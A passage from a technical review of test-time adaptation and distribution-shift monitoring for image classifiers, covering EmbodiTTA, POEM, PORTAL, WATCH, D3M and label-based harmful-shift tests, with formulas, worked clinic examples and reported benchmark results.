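EmbodiTTA comes closest to a true switch, because its model does not update at all between alarms. Ma and colleagues designed it for drones, augmented-reality glasses and other devices with little memory or battery power. It watches prediction entropy and can work with one image at a time. Since entropy varies a great deal from one image to the next, EmbodiTTA smooths it:

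Eₜ = 0.995 Eₜ₋₁ + 0.005 xₜ

Here xₜ is the entropy of the newest prediction and Eₜ is the smoothed value. After each adaptation, the device takes a baseline from roughly the next 100 images. It raises an alarm when E exceeds the baseline by five times E's usual standard deviation, which was 0.06 in the test on small photographs.

The smoothing determines the delay before an alarm. If a new corruption raises the average entropy by 0.3, E crosses the threshold after about 45 images. With a rise of 0.1, it takes about 180 images, and a rise of less than 0.06 triggers an alarm only by chance.

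After an alarm, the device collects 128 new images, or 512 on harder tasks. It stores sets of normalisation layers from other conditions, picks the set that best matches the new images and adapts from there, skipping high-entropy images. It then keeps the parameters fixed again.

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on the 15 corruptions in ten random orders. It missed an average of 1.2 changes per run. It took an average of 459 images to raise an alarm, and the averages for individual runs ranged from 262 to 837. It raised one false alarm in 1.5 million images. In a separate run it missed two changes, but accuracy rose after both, so neither required an update.

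With EmbodiTTA's other improvements removed, adapting only after an alarm reached 77.0% accuracy, 1.2 points below constant updating, and used 98.9% fewer images for updates. The full system processed 10,000 images in 239 seconds and used 47.2% less energy than its fastest rival, which took 453 seconds. The case for the alarm here is therefore that it saves computation. Constant updating did not collapse in this test, unlike Tent in the tests by Niloy and colleagues, so there was no lost accuracy to recover.

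The saving also depends on how long conditions last. Waiting for an alarm and then collecting 128 images takes up about 6% of a 10,000-image stretch. If conditions changed every 1,000 images, the same delay would take up more than half of each stretch.

False alarms do little harm in this design. When Ma and colleagues halved the threshold to 0.03, the system adapted 19 times in a stream with 15 changes, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.07 cut the adaptations to 12 and accuracy to 75.5%. An operator with enough computing power should therefore prefer a sensitive alarm, at least where each alarm starts a short, filtered adaptation. False alarms do more harm in the Drift Detection Method, because each one causes the whole classifier to be discarded.

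### What a label-free alarm can miss

None of these three detectors comes with a bound on false alarms. The thresholds of 15 standard deviations, 1.1 and 5 standard deviations worked on benchmarks, where the images mostly arrived in random order within each corruption. Real images arrive in runs of similar cases, and batch statistics depend strongly on the mix of classes. In experiments by Wang, Chi and colleagues, a network that took its means and variances from each batch had an error rate of 20% when the classes were well mixed and 79% when they were not. A detector that watches those statistics could therefore mistake a batch of mostly abnormal X-rays for a new machine. DA-TTA's average over three batches gives some protection, but not against longer runs.

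Entropy can also miss errors when a model is confidently wrong. EmbodiTTA takes each new baseline from the model it has just adapted. If a bad update has made that model overconfident, its low entropy becomes the baseline and doesn't trigger an alarm. The frozen copy that Niloy and colleagues use avoids this problem but requires running a second network. It also measures only whether the inputs have changed, so its readings would be the same whether the working model had adapted well or collapsed.

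Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) object in *When to Adapt* that detectors relying on a single signal, whether entropy or feature statistics, soon saturate and miss slow drift. The objection clearly applies to DA-TTA. If its loss grew by 1% with every batch, the short average would stay about 6% above the long one, and the loss could triple over 110 batches without an alarm. The objection applies less clearly to EmbodiTTA, whose baseline stays fixed between adaptations, so slow increases in entropy can add up until they cross the threshold.

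Antonazzi and colleagues built a detector for robots that move between indoor and outdoor scenes and label every pixel of their camera images. The robot adapts by loading a different blend of ready-made add-on weights, with no gradient steps. The detector tracks how far the images have moved from a running average, how well the loaded weights still match the surroundings, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. It triggers adaptation only when several of these signals indicate a change. The first signal is deliberately delayed until the visual change stops growing, because by then the robot is more likely to be in its new surroundings than halfway through the door. The detector cut the number of adaptations by two orders of magnitude compared with adapting at every frame, while maintaining accuracy.

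## The case for collecting evidence first and scaling each update to it

An alarm reduces a gradual build-up of evidence to a yes or a no. EmbodiTTA does not adapt a model when its smoothed entropy is just below the threshold but runs a full round of adaptation when the entropy is just above it, though the evidence is almost the same in both cases. The alternative is to scale each update to the strength of the evidence. Because evidence takes time to build up, this approach starts with a short period of monitoring without updates.

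*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces a method of this kind, POEM. It uses the entropies of the model's predictions to bet against "no change", and the current bet determines how far it moves the model. Like Tent, POEM adjusts only the normalisation layers, but it tries to bring the model's confidence on new images back to what it was on the old ones, whereas Tent makes predictions as confident as it can.

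### Betting on entropy ranks

Before deployment, POEM records the original model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, on each image in an unlabelled reference set. It then gives each new image a rank u, the share of reference entropies that are no higher than the new image's. A rank of 0.8 means that the model's entropy on this image is at least as high as on about 80% of the reference images. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. If a new scanner raises the model's entropy, the ranks drift upwards.

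Each new image multiplies the gambler's wealth S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ × (1 + e(u − 0.5))

The bet e lies between −2 and 2. A positive e wins when the model is less sure than usual, and a negative e when it is surer. A larger e, in either direction, stakes more of the wealth. While u averages 0.5, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair as long as POEM fixes e before u is known. Ville's inequality then applies, so a wealth of 100 again justifies an alarm at the 1% level, provided the reference set is accurate.

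Suppose every new image has a rank of exactly 0.8 and e is 1. Each image multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and the wealth passes 100 after 18 images. If every rank is 0.6 and e is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.05 and passing 100 takes 95 images. Real ranks vary, and this slows the growth because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. If half the ranks are 0.9 and half are 0.3, with e still at 0.5, the average rank is still 0.6 but reaching 100 takes about 120 images.

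This kind of bet responds only to the average rank. If a shift makes the model much more confident on half the images and much less confident on the rest, the average rank can stay at 0.5. The wealth then tends to shrink, which gives POEM no signal to adapt.

### From the bet to the update

The same bet gives each image a target entropy. A bet is in effect a guess about how the ranks are now distributed: betting 1 + e(u − 0.5) is the best policy if high ranks have become more common in exactly that proportion. Adding up this guessed density from 0 to u gives

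Q(u) = (e/2)u² + (1 − e/2)u

Q(u) is the share of new images that should rank at or below u if the guess is right. For an image at rank u, POEM sets the target entropy to the reference entropy at rank Q(u). With e = 1, an image at rank 0.8 gets a target at rank 0.72, so POEM tries to make the model somewhat more confident in its prediction for that image.

The distance between the two ranks is

u − Q(u) = (e/2) × u(1 − u)

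When e is 0, the target equals the image's current entropy, so there is nothing to correct. When e is 0.07, an image at rank 0.8 gets a target at rank 0.794, approximately, so the update is tiny. The distance between an image's rank and its target's rank is greatest in the middle of the ranking, where it is e/8.

POEM then takes a gradient step to reduce ½(Z − Z̃)², where Z is the image's entropy and Z̃ is its target. With the target held fixed, the gradient of this loss is (Z − Z̃) times the gradient of the entropy, so the step is Tent's step scaled by the distance from the target. Unlike Tent, POEM can also correct overconfidence. If the model becomes too confident, the ranks fall below 0.5, e turns negative, the targets rise above the current entropies, and the updates make the model less confident.

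Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimising and matching entropy with two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and a classifier whose boundary is at 0, the best position. On unchanged data, minimising entropy pushed the boundary away from 0 until the classifier collapsed, while matching kept the boundary close to 0. When they moved both curves one unit to the right, matching moved the boundary with them and restored most of the lost accuracy, but minimising entropy made the classifier collapse again. The matching targets in this example came from the full distribution of test entropies, which a deployed system would not have.

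A perfect bet would reproduce that ideal target. Bar and colleagues prove that if the bet is the true ratio between the new and old distributions of entropy, the targets are an optimal transport map, meaning they turn the new distribution into the old one with the least total movement. POEM's straight-line bet only approximates that ratio.

For real images, POEM uses EATA's entropy filter and EATA's weighting, which gives extra weight to images the model classifies confidently. The weight is 1 at the filter's threshold and rises to about 250 as entropy falls to zero.

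### How POEM learns the bet

Nobody knows in advance how large e should be, so POEM starts at 0 and learns it from past ranks. After each image it computes

g = (u − 0.5)/(1 + e(u − 0.5))

which is positive when a larger e would have won more on that image. It then moves e by

0.072 × g/√(sum of all g² so far, including this one)

The division makes the rule insensitive to the scale of the evidence. After the first image, the sum contains only one term, so g divided by the sum's square root is either 1 or −1. The first image therefore moves e by the full 0.072, whether its rank is 0.51 or 0.99, and determines which way POEM initially bets.

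Later images move e less. If all the deviations are alike, the second image moves e by 0.072/√2, the third by 0.072/√3, and so on. At this rate, e passes 0.3 after about eight images but needs roughly 60 consistent ones to reach 1. This learning time adds to the delay in detection. If every rank is 0.8, a gambler who starts at e = 0 and learns by this rule takes about 37 images to reach a wealth of 100, while one who starts at e = 1 takes 18.

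Bar and colleagues prove that after t images, the learner's log wealth is below that of the best fixed bet by at most a multiple of √t. At their settings, the bound is too loose to help early on. After 100 images at rank 0.8, the best fixed bet they allow would have a log wealth of about 43, while the bound permits a shortfall of more than 200.

The rule also responds more slowly the longer it runs, because the sum under the root never shrinks. After 1,000 unshifted images, e takes about 540 images at rank 0.8 to reach 1, compared with about 60 for a new learner. The mammography clinic would collect 13,000 images in a year without a change. After a scanner replacement, the bet would then need about 1,800 consistent images, which would take seven weeks to collect. Restarting the learner from time to time would restore its speed but also bring back its erratic first step.

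### The delay of 100 examples

In all their experiments, Bar and colleagues ran POEM's monitor on the first 100 examples without changing the model. They say this "action delay" is meant to let the monitor accumulate enough evidence before the first update and to limit the influence of noisy initial data. They describe the delay in their implementation details, but their published algorithm doesn't include it.

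POEM starts updating after a fixed number of images, whether or not its wealth has reached the alarm threshold. Suppose a shift raises the average rank to 0.6 and the ranks vary as much as they normally do. After 100 images the wealth is typically only about 8, well short of the 100 required for an alarm at the 1% level, but POEM starts updating anyway. It also starts updating then if the wealth is below 1 because nothing has changed, and relies on e being small.

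Waiting does improve the direction of the bet. Without any shift, e typically ends up about 0.12 from zero by chance after 10 images and about 0.13 after 100. With the average rank at 0.6, e is typically about 0.11 after 10 images, which is indistinguishable from that noise, and about 0.36 after 100. A model that began updating after 10 images would quite often move the wrong way.

The early updates would be small even without the delay. With e at 0.12, no target is more than 0.015 in rank from the image's current position. The scaling therefore already protects somewhat against noisy first examples, and it is unclear how much the delay adds. Bar and colleagues report experiments only with a delay of 100, so their results cannot show what length is best.

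The POEM paper also does not describe restarting the delay when conditions change again, and one of its streams suggests that the delay ran only once. That stream contained 100 images of each of 15 corruptions, so a delay that restarted at every corruption would have prevented all adaptation. POEM still raised one network's accuracy on the stream, so the model must have gone unadapted through the first corruption and then updated through the other 14 without another delay.

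The delay applies only at the start of monitoring. In the corruption streams, the shift started then too, so the 100 examples were all evidence about a real shift. A hospital would more likely switch the system on while its old scanner was working well. At 250 cases a week, the delay would be over in two days, and when the new scanner arrived months later, POEM would update from the first image.

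### Results on corrupted images

Bar and colleagues tested POEM mainly on ImageNet-C, using a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet50. They chose versions whose normalisation layers compute their averages within each image, so that every method could adapt to one image at a time. They used a random quarter of ImageNet's validation images, without labels, as the reference set. They left the corrupted versions of those images out of the test and repeated each experiment ten times with different random splits.

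In the simplest test, the model received images with a single corruption at the highest severity. The first two columns of the table give accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The other two columns are from running the ResNet on ordinary images, where adaptation was unnecessary. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column is the squared size of the total change to the adjusted parameters.

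| Method | ViT, corrupted | ResNet50, corrupted | Calibration error, unshifted | Parameter change, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.65 | 31.44 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Tent | 62.21 | 25.46 | 8.94 | 5.90 |
| CoTTA | 55.34 | 23.90 | 3.41 | 29.08 |
| SAR | 64.03 | 36.01 | 2.50 | 8.14 |
| EATA | 64.14 | 38.63 | 7.09 | 10.53 |
| POEM | 67.36 | 38.90 | 2.43 | 0.17 |

On the ViT, POEM was the best method on all 15 corruptions and beat EATA by 3.2 points on average. These are strong results for 2024. CoTTA's results are probably too low, though, because Bar and colleagues tuned its step size for a different test.

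The ResNet results are much less even. POEM's average lead over EATA was only 0.3 points. It was the best method on nine corruptions, often by a wide margin. On Gaussian noise, for example, it scored 39.9%, against 31.2% for EATA and 22.1% for the unadapted network. But it scored 21.6% on snow, against 40.3% for the unadapted network, and 9.1% on elastic distortion, against 18.6%. It also did worse than the unadapted network on frost and, slightly, on defocus blur. EATA did worse than the unadapted network on only two corruptions, by at most 2 points, so an operator who cares about the worst case would prefer EATA on this network.

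On fog, POEM's average of 35.6% has a standard error of 7.5 points over ten runs, so individual runs must have differed by tens of points. This suggests the model collapsed in some runs and adapted well in others.

Bar and colleagues also tested POEM on streams in which the corruption changed every 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images. On the ViT, POEM improved on the unadapted model at every segment length and adapted faster than the other methods. On the ResNet, it had a clear advantage over the other methods only when each corruption lasted at least 500 images. With 2,000 images per corruption, it beat EATA by 1.3 points and the unadapted network by 4.6. POEM also did better than EATA on the ViT when the type of corruption stayed the same and its severity rose and fell every 1,000 images.

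Without the borrowed filter and weights, matching entropies still let POEM raise the ViT's accuracy from 51.7% to 60.6%, more than half of its full gain. The ResNet's accuracy rose only from 31.5% to 32.5%, so about six-sevenths of its gain depended on the filter and weights. Part of the weights' benefit may come from faster learning, because every image that passes the filter has a weight of at least 1, which makes every step larger.

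On small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, POEM was competitive with Tent, EATA and SAR. It stayed competitive over 112,500 images without a reset or a penalty against forgetting, and it ran about twice as fast as SAR. Its accuracy also depended less on the step size than Tent's or SAR's did, which matters because a deployed system has no labels to tune it with. Bar and colleagues also adapted a classifier of ordinary photographs to the art, clip art and product images in Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects. All the methods gained little there, and POEM performed about as well as SAR.

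The longest of these streams is far shorter than the 7.5 million images on which Press and colleagues saw other methods decline. Bar and colleagues suggest that resets or a penalty could make POEM more robust over long periods, and that its wealth could be used to decide when to reset. The method they tested has neither resets nor a penalty.

### When nothing has changed

The results on unshifted images are the strongest support for scaling each update to the evidence. POEM had nothing to adapt to, so its bet stayed near zero. On the ResNet, its total parameter change was less than a thirtieth of Tent's, which was the next smallest. On the ViT, the total change was 0.32 for POEM, 0.86 for SAR and 6.70 for EATA.

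This difference is clearer in calibration than in accuracy, since no method lost more than about a third of a percentage point of accuracy on unshifted images. Tent and EATA left the ResNet far more confident than its accuracy justified, whereas POEM left its calibration unchanged. This matters to a clinic that recalls women whose scores pass a threshold, because a change in calibration can change who is recalled even when the ranking of the images stays the same.

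The wealth behaved as the theory predicts. On unshifted images, the ResNet's wealth stayed below 1. On slightly brightened images, it reached about 10²⁰⁰ when the model did not adapt. When POEM adapted the model, the wealth grew at first and then levelled off, because the entropies had become similar to the reference entropies and left no difference to bet on.

### Confidence can recover without accuracy

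A plateau in the wealth shows that the model's confidence is back to normal, but its answers may still be wrong. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) make this objection to POEM's test in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, arguing that a change in entropy may or may not mean a loss of accuracy.

The objection applies to the updates as well as to the test. If the updates pushed every image's score towards "abnormal", the X-ray classifier that became unsure after a change of equipment would eventually become confident again, and the average rank would return to 0.5 with half the answers wrong. POEM's brake stops confidence from rising without limit, but a classifier can give nearly every input the same answer at an ordinary level of confidence. Something similar may have happened to the ResNet on snow.

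Even when adaptation works, it can cause a milder problem, overconfidence. Corrupted photographs are harder to classify, so a well-calibrated model should be less confident about them. The ViT was right about 84% of the time on ordinary images and 67% of the time on corrupted ones after POEM had adapted it. If POEM had matched the entropies exactly, the model would have been as confident at 67% accuracy as it had been at 84%. Bar and colleagues report calibration only for unshifted images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

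A change in the mix of classes could trigger needless updates. The guarantee on false alarms also becomes less reliable once the model starts to change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) found that, in simulations without drift, a similar monitor raised false alarms in all 60 runs when its scores came from a pipeline that was itself learning.

Later papers give little evidence of how good POEM is. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) compares its method with Tent, EATA, SAR and DeYO on ImageNet-C, and *Adapt in the Wild* uses a similar set of baselines, but neither set includes POEM. *POEM* (2025) presents an unrelated method with the same name, and its ImageNet-C results are easy to mistake for a replication.

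### Using a few labels as the evidence

A more direct way to collect evidence is to check whether an update helps before using it. The PORTAL system in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, but it needs a small number of true labels.

For each batch, PORTAL collects predictions from several candidates, such as the unchanged model and a version with recomputed normalisation statistics. It fixes these predictions before requesting any labels, then requests labels for images on which the candidates disagree, since labels for the other images would not help choose between them. Each label tests every candidate. PORTAL stops when the remaining labels could not change which candidate leads, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label. It then uses the leading candidate's predictions for the rest of the batch.

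Zhang and colleagues tested PORTAL on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, with the images arriving in blocks of one class. Recomputing the normalisation statistics and averaging over mirrored views cut accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. PORTAL, choosing among the same predictions, scored 51.3%, and almost all of its benefit came from not intervening.

More evidence helps only if it is representative. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the expected loss when one candidate is truly better by Δ, the labelled images misstate that lead by an average of b, and the choice rests on m labels:

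expected loss = Δ × Φ(−√m(Δ + b)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one image. Suppose one candidate is better by 2 percentage points, but the labelled images understate its lead by 3 points, and σ is 0.5. The system then chooses the wrong candidate 58% of the time with 100 labels and 98% of the time with 10,000. Waiting longer would also make a monitor like POEM's more likely to err if its reference set were biased.

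The value of checking first also depends on how risky the updates are. In another PACS test, always using an altered view of the images lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while selecting when to use it raised accuracy by 2.3. On VLCS, a harder test of transfer between image collections, selection reduced the loss from 11.3 points to 0.4. But on 750,000 ImageNet-C images, where the candidate was an updated model that usually helped, always using the update gained 1.4 points, while selecting gained only 0.6 and required about four labels per batch on top of those used for trial updates.

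## The case for alarms about lost accuracy, with repair left to people

The policies described so far all let software change the model. Under the remaining policy, software leaves the parameters unchanged and raises an alarm only about lost accuracy, and people decide what to do.

This policy assumes that many shifts do no harm. A classifier that separates two classes well can still do so when one class becomes more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms about such shifts cause delays and raise the cost of running a model. They say an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is covariate shift or label shift, because real shifts are often a mixture of the two. In an epidemic, for example, both the share of patients with a disease and its symptoms can change.

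Cobb and Van Looveren describe a skin clinic where the ages of patients vary through the day. The model has learned from patients of all ages, so a batch of mostly elderly patients doesn't make it less accurate, but a monitor that compares the batch with the reference set would still raise an alarm, and someone would have to respond. An alarm based on error would not go off in this case, but it could still go off for other changes that operators already expect. For example, a classifier of animal photographs may predictably do worse at night.

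### Comparing two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas's four-step test needs true labels for at least some examples, though the labels may arrive late.

1. Before deployment, measure the model's error on labelled reference examples and add a margin for chance. The result, U, is an upper bound on the model's true error under the old conditions.
2. Choose a tolerance c, the rise in error that people are willing to accept.
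3. After each new labelled example, average all the errors since deployment and subtract a margin for chance. The result, Lₜ, is a lower bound on the true running error.
4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + c.

An ordinary confidence bound is enough for the reference error, which the operator calculates once, but the bound on the running error must be anytime-valid because the operator checks that error after every example.

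If the true running error never exceeds the true reference error by more than c, a false alarm can happen only if U is below the true reference error or Lₜ is at some point above the true running error. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically allow each bound a failure probability of δ/2, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee requires independent examples and a measure of error with a fixed maximum, but the distribution may drift in any way.

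In the simulations with 1,000 reference examples, U, the upper bound on the reference error, was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a similar margin, a chest X-ray classifier that got 10% of its reference images wrong would have an upper bound of 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound when the lower bound on the classifier's running error passed 17.5%.

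Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a network on corrupted images of handwritten digits, tolerating a 10-point rise in error. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error enough for an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to the human eye. On small photographs, they monitored a model that gives a set of possible labels, and counted a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the right label as harmful. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused such a drop. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm for all of these corruptions.

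### The delay from a running average

Because the test averages every error since deployment, a long good record dilutes a recent failure. Suppose the error rate rises by D after t₀ clean examples. After n more examples, the running error has risen by

nD/(t₀ + n)

This exceeds the tolerance c when nD > c(t₀ + n), which means

n > c·t₀/(D − c)

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the error rises by 25 points after 4,000 clean examples. Then n is 200/0.20, or 1,000. At 250 cases a week, a clinic that had 16 good weeks would go through four bad ones before the running error reached the tolerance. If the same failure came after a full good year, reaching the tolerance would take 13 weeks. If the error rose by only 10 points after the 16 good weeks, it would take another 16 weeks.

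These figures don't account for chance. The margins in U and Lₜ lengthen the delay, as a larger c would. Adding just the 2.5-point margin for U raises the number of examples from 1,000 to about 1,700.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* presents the running average as a way to detect persistent decline rather than momentary lapses. That is a sensible aim, but with a running average, how long a decline must last to count as persistent depends on how long the model worked well before it.

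Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy of starting a new test at every example also works here, because a test that starts when the conditions change has no earlier results to dilute the new errors. But this guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ examples. With δ at 1%, that is 100 examples, less than half a week at the clinic. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the clinic would have to set δ at 1/13,000, which widens the margins. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another method for detecting harmful shifts, and its expected delay varies inversely with the rise in error.

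### Adjusting to mild shifts

A monitor can also be designed to account for a mild shift before raising an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two betting monitors side by side. One uses only the inputs. The other needs labels because it uses the model's errors, ranking the distance between each prediction and the true answer among the distances in the reference set.

When the wealth of the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH trains a small classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It uses this classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become:

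w(x) = (density of x among new inputs)/(density of x among old inputs)

WATCH then weights each reference example by w(x) when it ranks the new errors. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, the model's past errors on young adults count for more. WATCH adjusts the reference ranking and the model's prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

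If only the mix of inputs has changed and w is accurate, the new ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error monitor's wealth stays low. The wealth grows if the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or if the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for any weighting to work. Comparing the two monitors helps people find the cause. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift, but if only the error monitor does, the cause is probably a concept shift.

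Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people in a way that did not push the intervals' coverage below its 90% target. An ordinary betting monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH raised none and narrowed the intervals. On small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when they brightened some of the images slightly or moderately, but it did when they severely brightened 70% of the images.

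An alarm from WATCH means the weighting did not explain the errors. That usually indicates lost accuracy, but unusually small errors can also trigger an alarm, so people still have to check whether the errors grew or shrank.

Prinster and colleagues also compared detection delays after a concept shift. They applied Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to how often the prediction intervals missed the true answer, with a tolerance of zero. The table gives the average delay, measured in examples. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, both methods start afresh at every example, and the average time to a false alarm is at least 20,000 examples.

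| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH raised an alarm more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, but restarting both tests removed most of that advantage. Restarting shortened WATCH's delay by only 14 to 34 examples but shortened the other test's by more than 400, which suggests that the running average caused much of the other test's delay. Restarts also make Podkopaev and Ramdas's test much slower to compute, because its running time then grows with the square of the number of examples.

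### Predicting the model's errors

The main obstacle to this approach in a screening clinic is the delay in getting labels. A test that waited for follow-up screens would measure how accurate the model was three years ago.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. In one test, a classifier of celebrity photographs did badly on men with blond hair, so the second model could predict many of the errors just by recognising such men.

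Amoukou and colleagues found that predicted errors are too inaccurate to put straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, but still rank examples fairly well. The researchers therefore use labelled reference data to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a high true error and one for flagging an example as a likely high error. They pick the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping at most 20% of the flags wrong.

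Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the reference X-rays as having high errors. It correctly flags 8% of the reference images, falsely flags 2%, and misses another 3% that have high errors, so 11% have high errors in total. After a change of equipment, it flags 25% of the new images. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of images, at least 23% of the new images have high errors. The alarm goes off when the gap between 23% and 11% exceeds the tolerance and the margins for chance. A more sensitive version compares the 23% with the 8% of reference images that the estimator flagged correctly.

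The guarantee on false alarms depends on that assumption. Amoukou and colleagues checked it against the true labels and found that it held in only about half of their tests. Where it failed, false flags often rose by less than 1 percentage point.

On four tabular datasets, including house prices and credit applications, the sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A detector that directly used the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures count a shift as harmful if the same detector would have raised an alarm with true labels, so they measure how much worse the detector does without labels, not how good it is overall.

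A more realistic test used American census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model in each state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Their detector found 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms came about 430 examples after the change on average, even though 3,300 clean examples beforehand diluted the running average. The tolerance was zero, so the average had to rise only enough to exceed the margins for chance. An alarm was much more informative than the absence of one, since the detector missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

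### Using the model's own uncertainty

Schirmer and colleagues flag examples on which the classifier itself is unsure, without using the second model. They measure uncertainty as 1 minus the highest class probability, so a prediction of cancer with 60% probability has an uncertainty of 0.4. They designed the method for models that keep adapting, and they monitor the average error of the successive versions.

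For errors that are simply right or wrong, the logic fits in one line:

error rate = share flagged − false flags + missed errors

Here false flags are correct predictions that the monitor flagged, and missed errors are wrong predictions that it did not flag, both as shares of all examples. The monitor can count the flags but needs labels to know the other two terms. Schirmer and colleagues measure the share of false flags on the reference set and subtract it from the current share of flags. The result is a valid lower bound on the error rate as long as

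false flags now ≤ false flags on the reference set + missed errors now

This condition is easier to meet than the one Amoukou and colleagues need, because missed errors can offset extra false flags.

Adaptation changes how confident a model is, so a fixed threshold for flagging would soon be wrong. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues run the new model on 1,000 labelled reference examples and reset the threshold to the value that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

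They tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR. It raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When severe noise was present from the start, it raised an alarm within 25 batches. It also detected a collapse that the experimenters had caused by setting Tent's learning rate too high.

The 25-batch delay is a best case, because no clean examples came first to dilute the errors. The monitor also allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, far looser than the 1% in the comparison with WATCH. Schirmer and colleagues say the delay may still be too long where a late alarm is much worse than a false one.

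### Disagreement between models

Several classifiers that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, and this can be a sign that the deployed model has become unreliable. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build a monitor called D3M on this idea. They train the last layer of the network to produce a range of plausible predictions for each input.

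Before deployment, D3M draws many small sets of reference examples. For each set, it samples several versions of the predictions, compares each version with the model's usual answers and records the highest rate of disagreement. After deployment, it repeats the calculation on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is higher than for, say, 90% of the reference sets.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on batches of 10, 20 and 50 examples. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it detected the harmful shift 89%, 93% and 99% of the time. On heart patients from a new hospital, the rates were 38%, 25% and 69%, and they varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that results from so few examples are noisy and that confirming harm may take more examples.

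They also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, accuracy dropped and D3M detected the drop.

D3M's false-alarm rate applies to each batch, not to the monitor's lifetime. At the 10% level used for the small batches, a clinic that checked every 50 cases would have a false alarm every two weeks on average.

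Disagreement can also mislead, because two classifiers that agree on all the old data may differ on new data even if the deployed one is right. Amoukou and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Detectron, an older method that trains a second classifier to agree with the first on old data and disagree on new data. Detectron raised a false alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials on batches of 100 drawn before any shift had begun. D3M compares the disagreement with its usual level, which gives some protection, but its theory still assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed.

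### When the stand-in fails too

All three label-free monitors learn to recognize errors from old data. Critics object that a shift severe enough to break the model may also break the monitor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* makes a version of this objection, pointing out that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are hard to validate. Schirmer and colleagues agree that checking their own assumptions requires labels.

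Amoukou and colleagues reply that their estimator only has to rank most examples correctly, even if it predicts errors inaccurately. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors and still gave useful flags after a shift. They argue that false flags would increase greatly only under a shift aimed specifically at the rare examples that look difficult but that the model gets right. Schirmer and colleagues likewise found that their condition held in nearly all cases. Most violations were small and came early, when the margins for chance are widest.

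These replies deal mainly with false alarms and are less reassuring about missed ones. If a shift makes a model confidently wrong, missed errors rise, but the share of flags may not. The condition that Schirmer and colleagues need then becomes easier to satisfy, so their guarantee holds while the monitor raises no alarm. Their alarm also failed under severe shift when they monitored methods that adapt only a network's last layer. These methods made the model's uncertainty nearly the same for every image. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class centre worked better, but an operator would have to know in advance that uncertainty was the wrong signal.

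None of these monitors can detect pure concept shift, as in the vaccination example. So although a label-free alarm is a good reason to investigate, the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

### Adding a few true labels

A small number of labels removes the need for these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* uses another model to label most of the new examples and corrects the result with a few true labels:

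estimated error = A + B − C

A is the deployed model's error on the unlabelled examples, judged by the synthetic labels. B is its error on the labelled examples, judged by the true labels, and C is its error on the same labelled examples, judged by synthetic labels. If A is 12%, B is 15% and C is 11%, the estimate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%.

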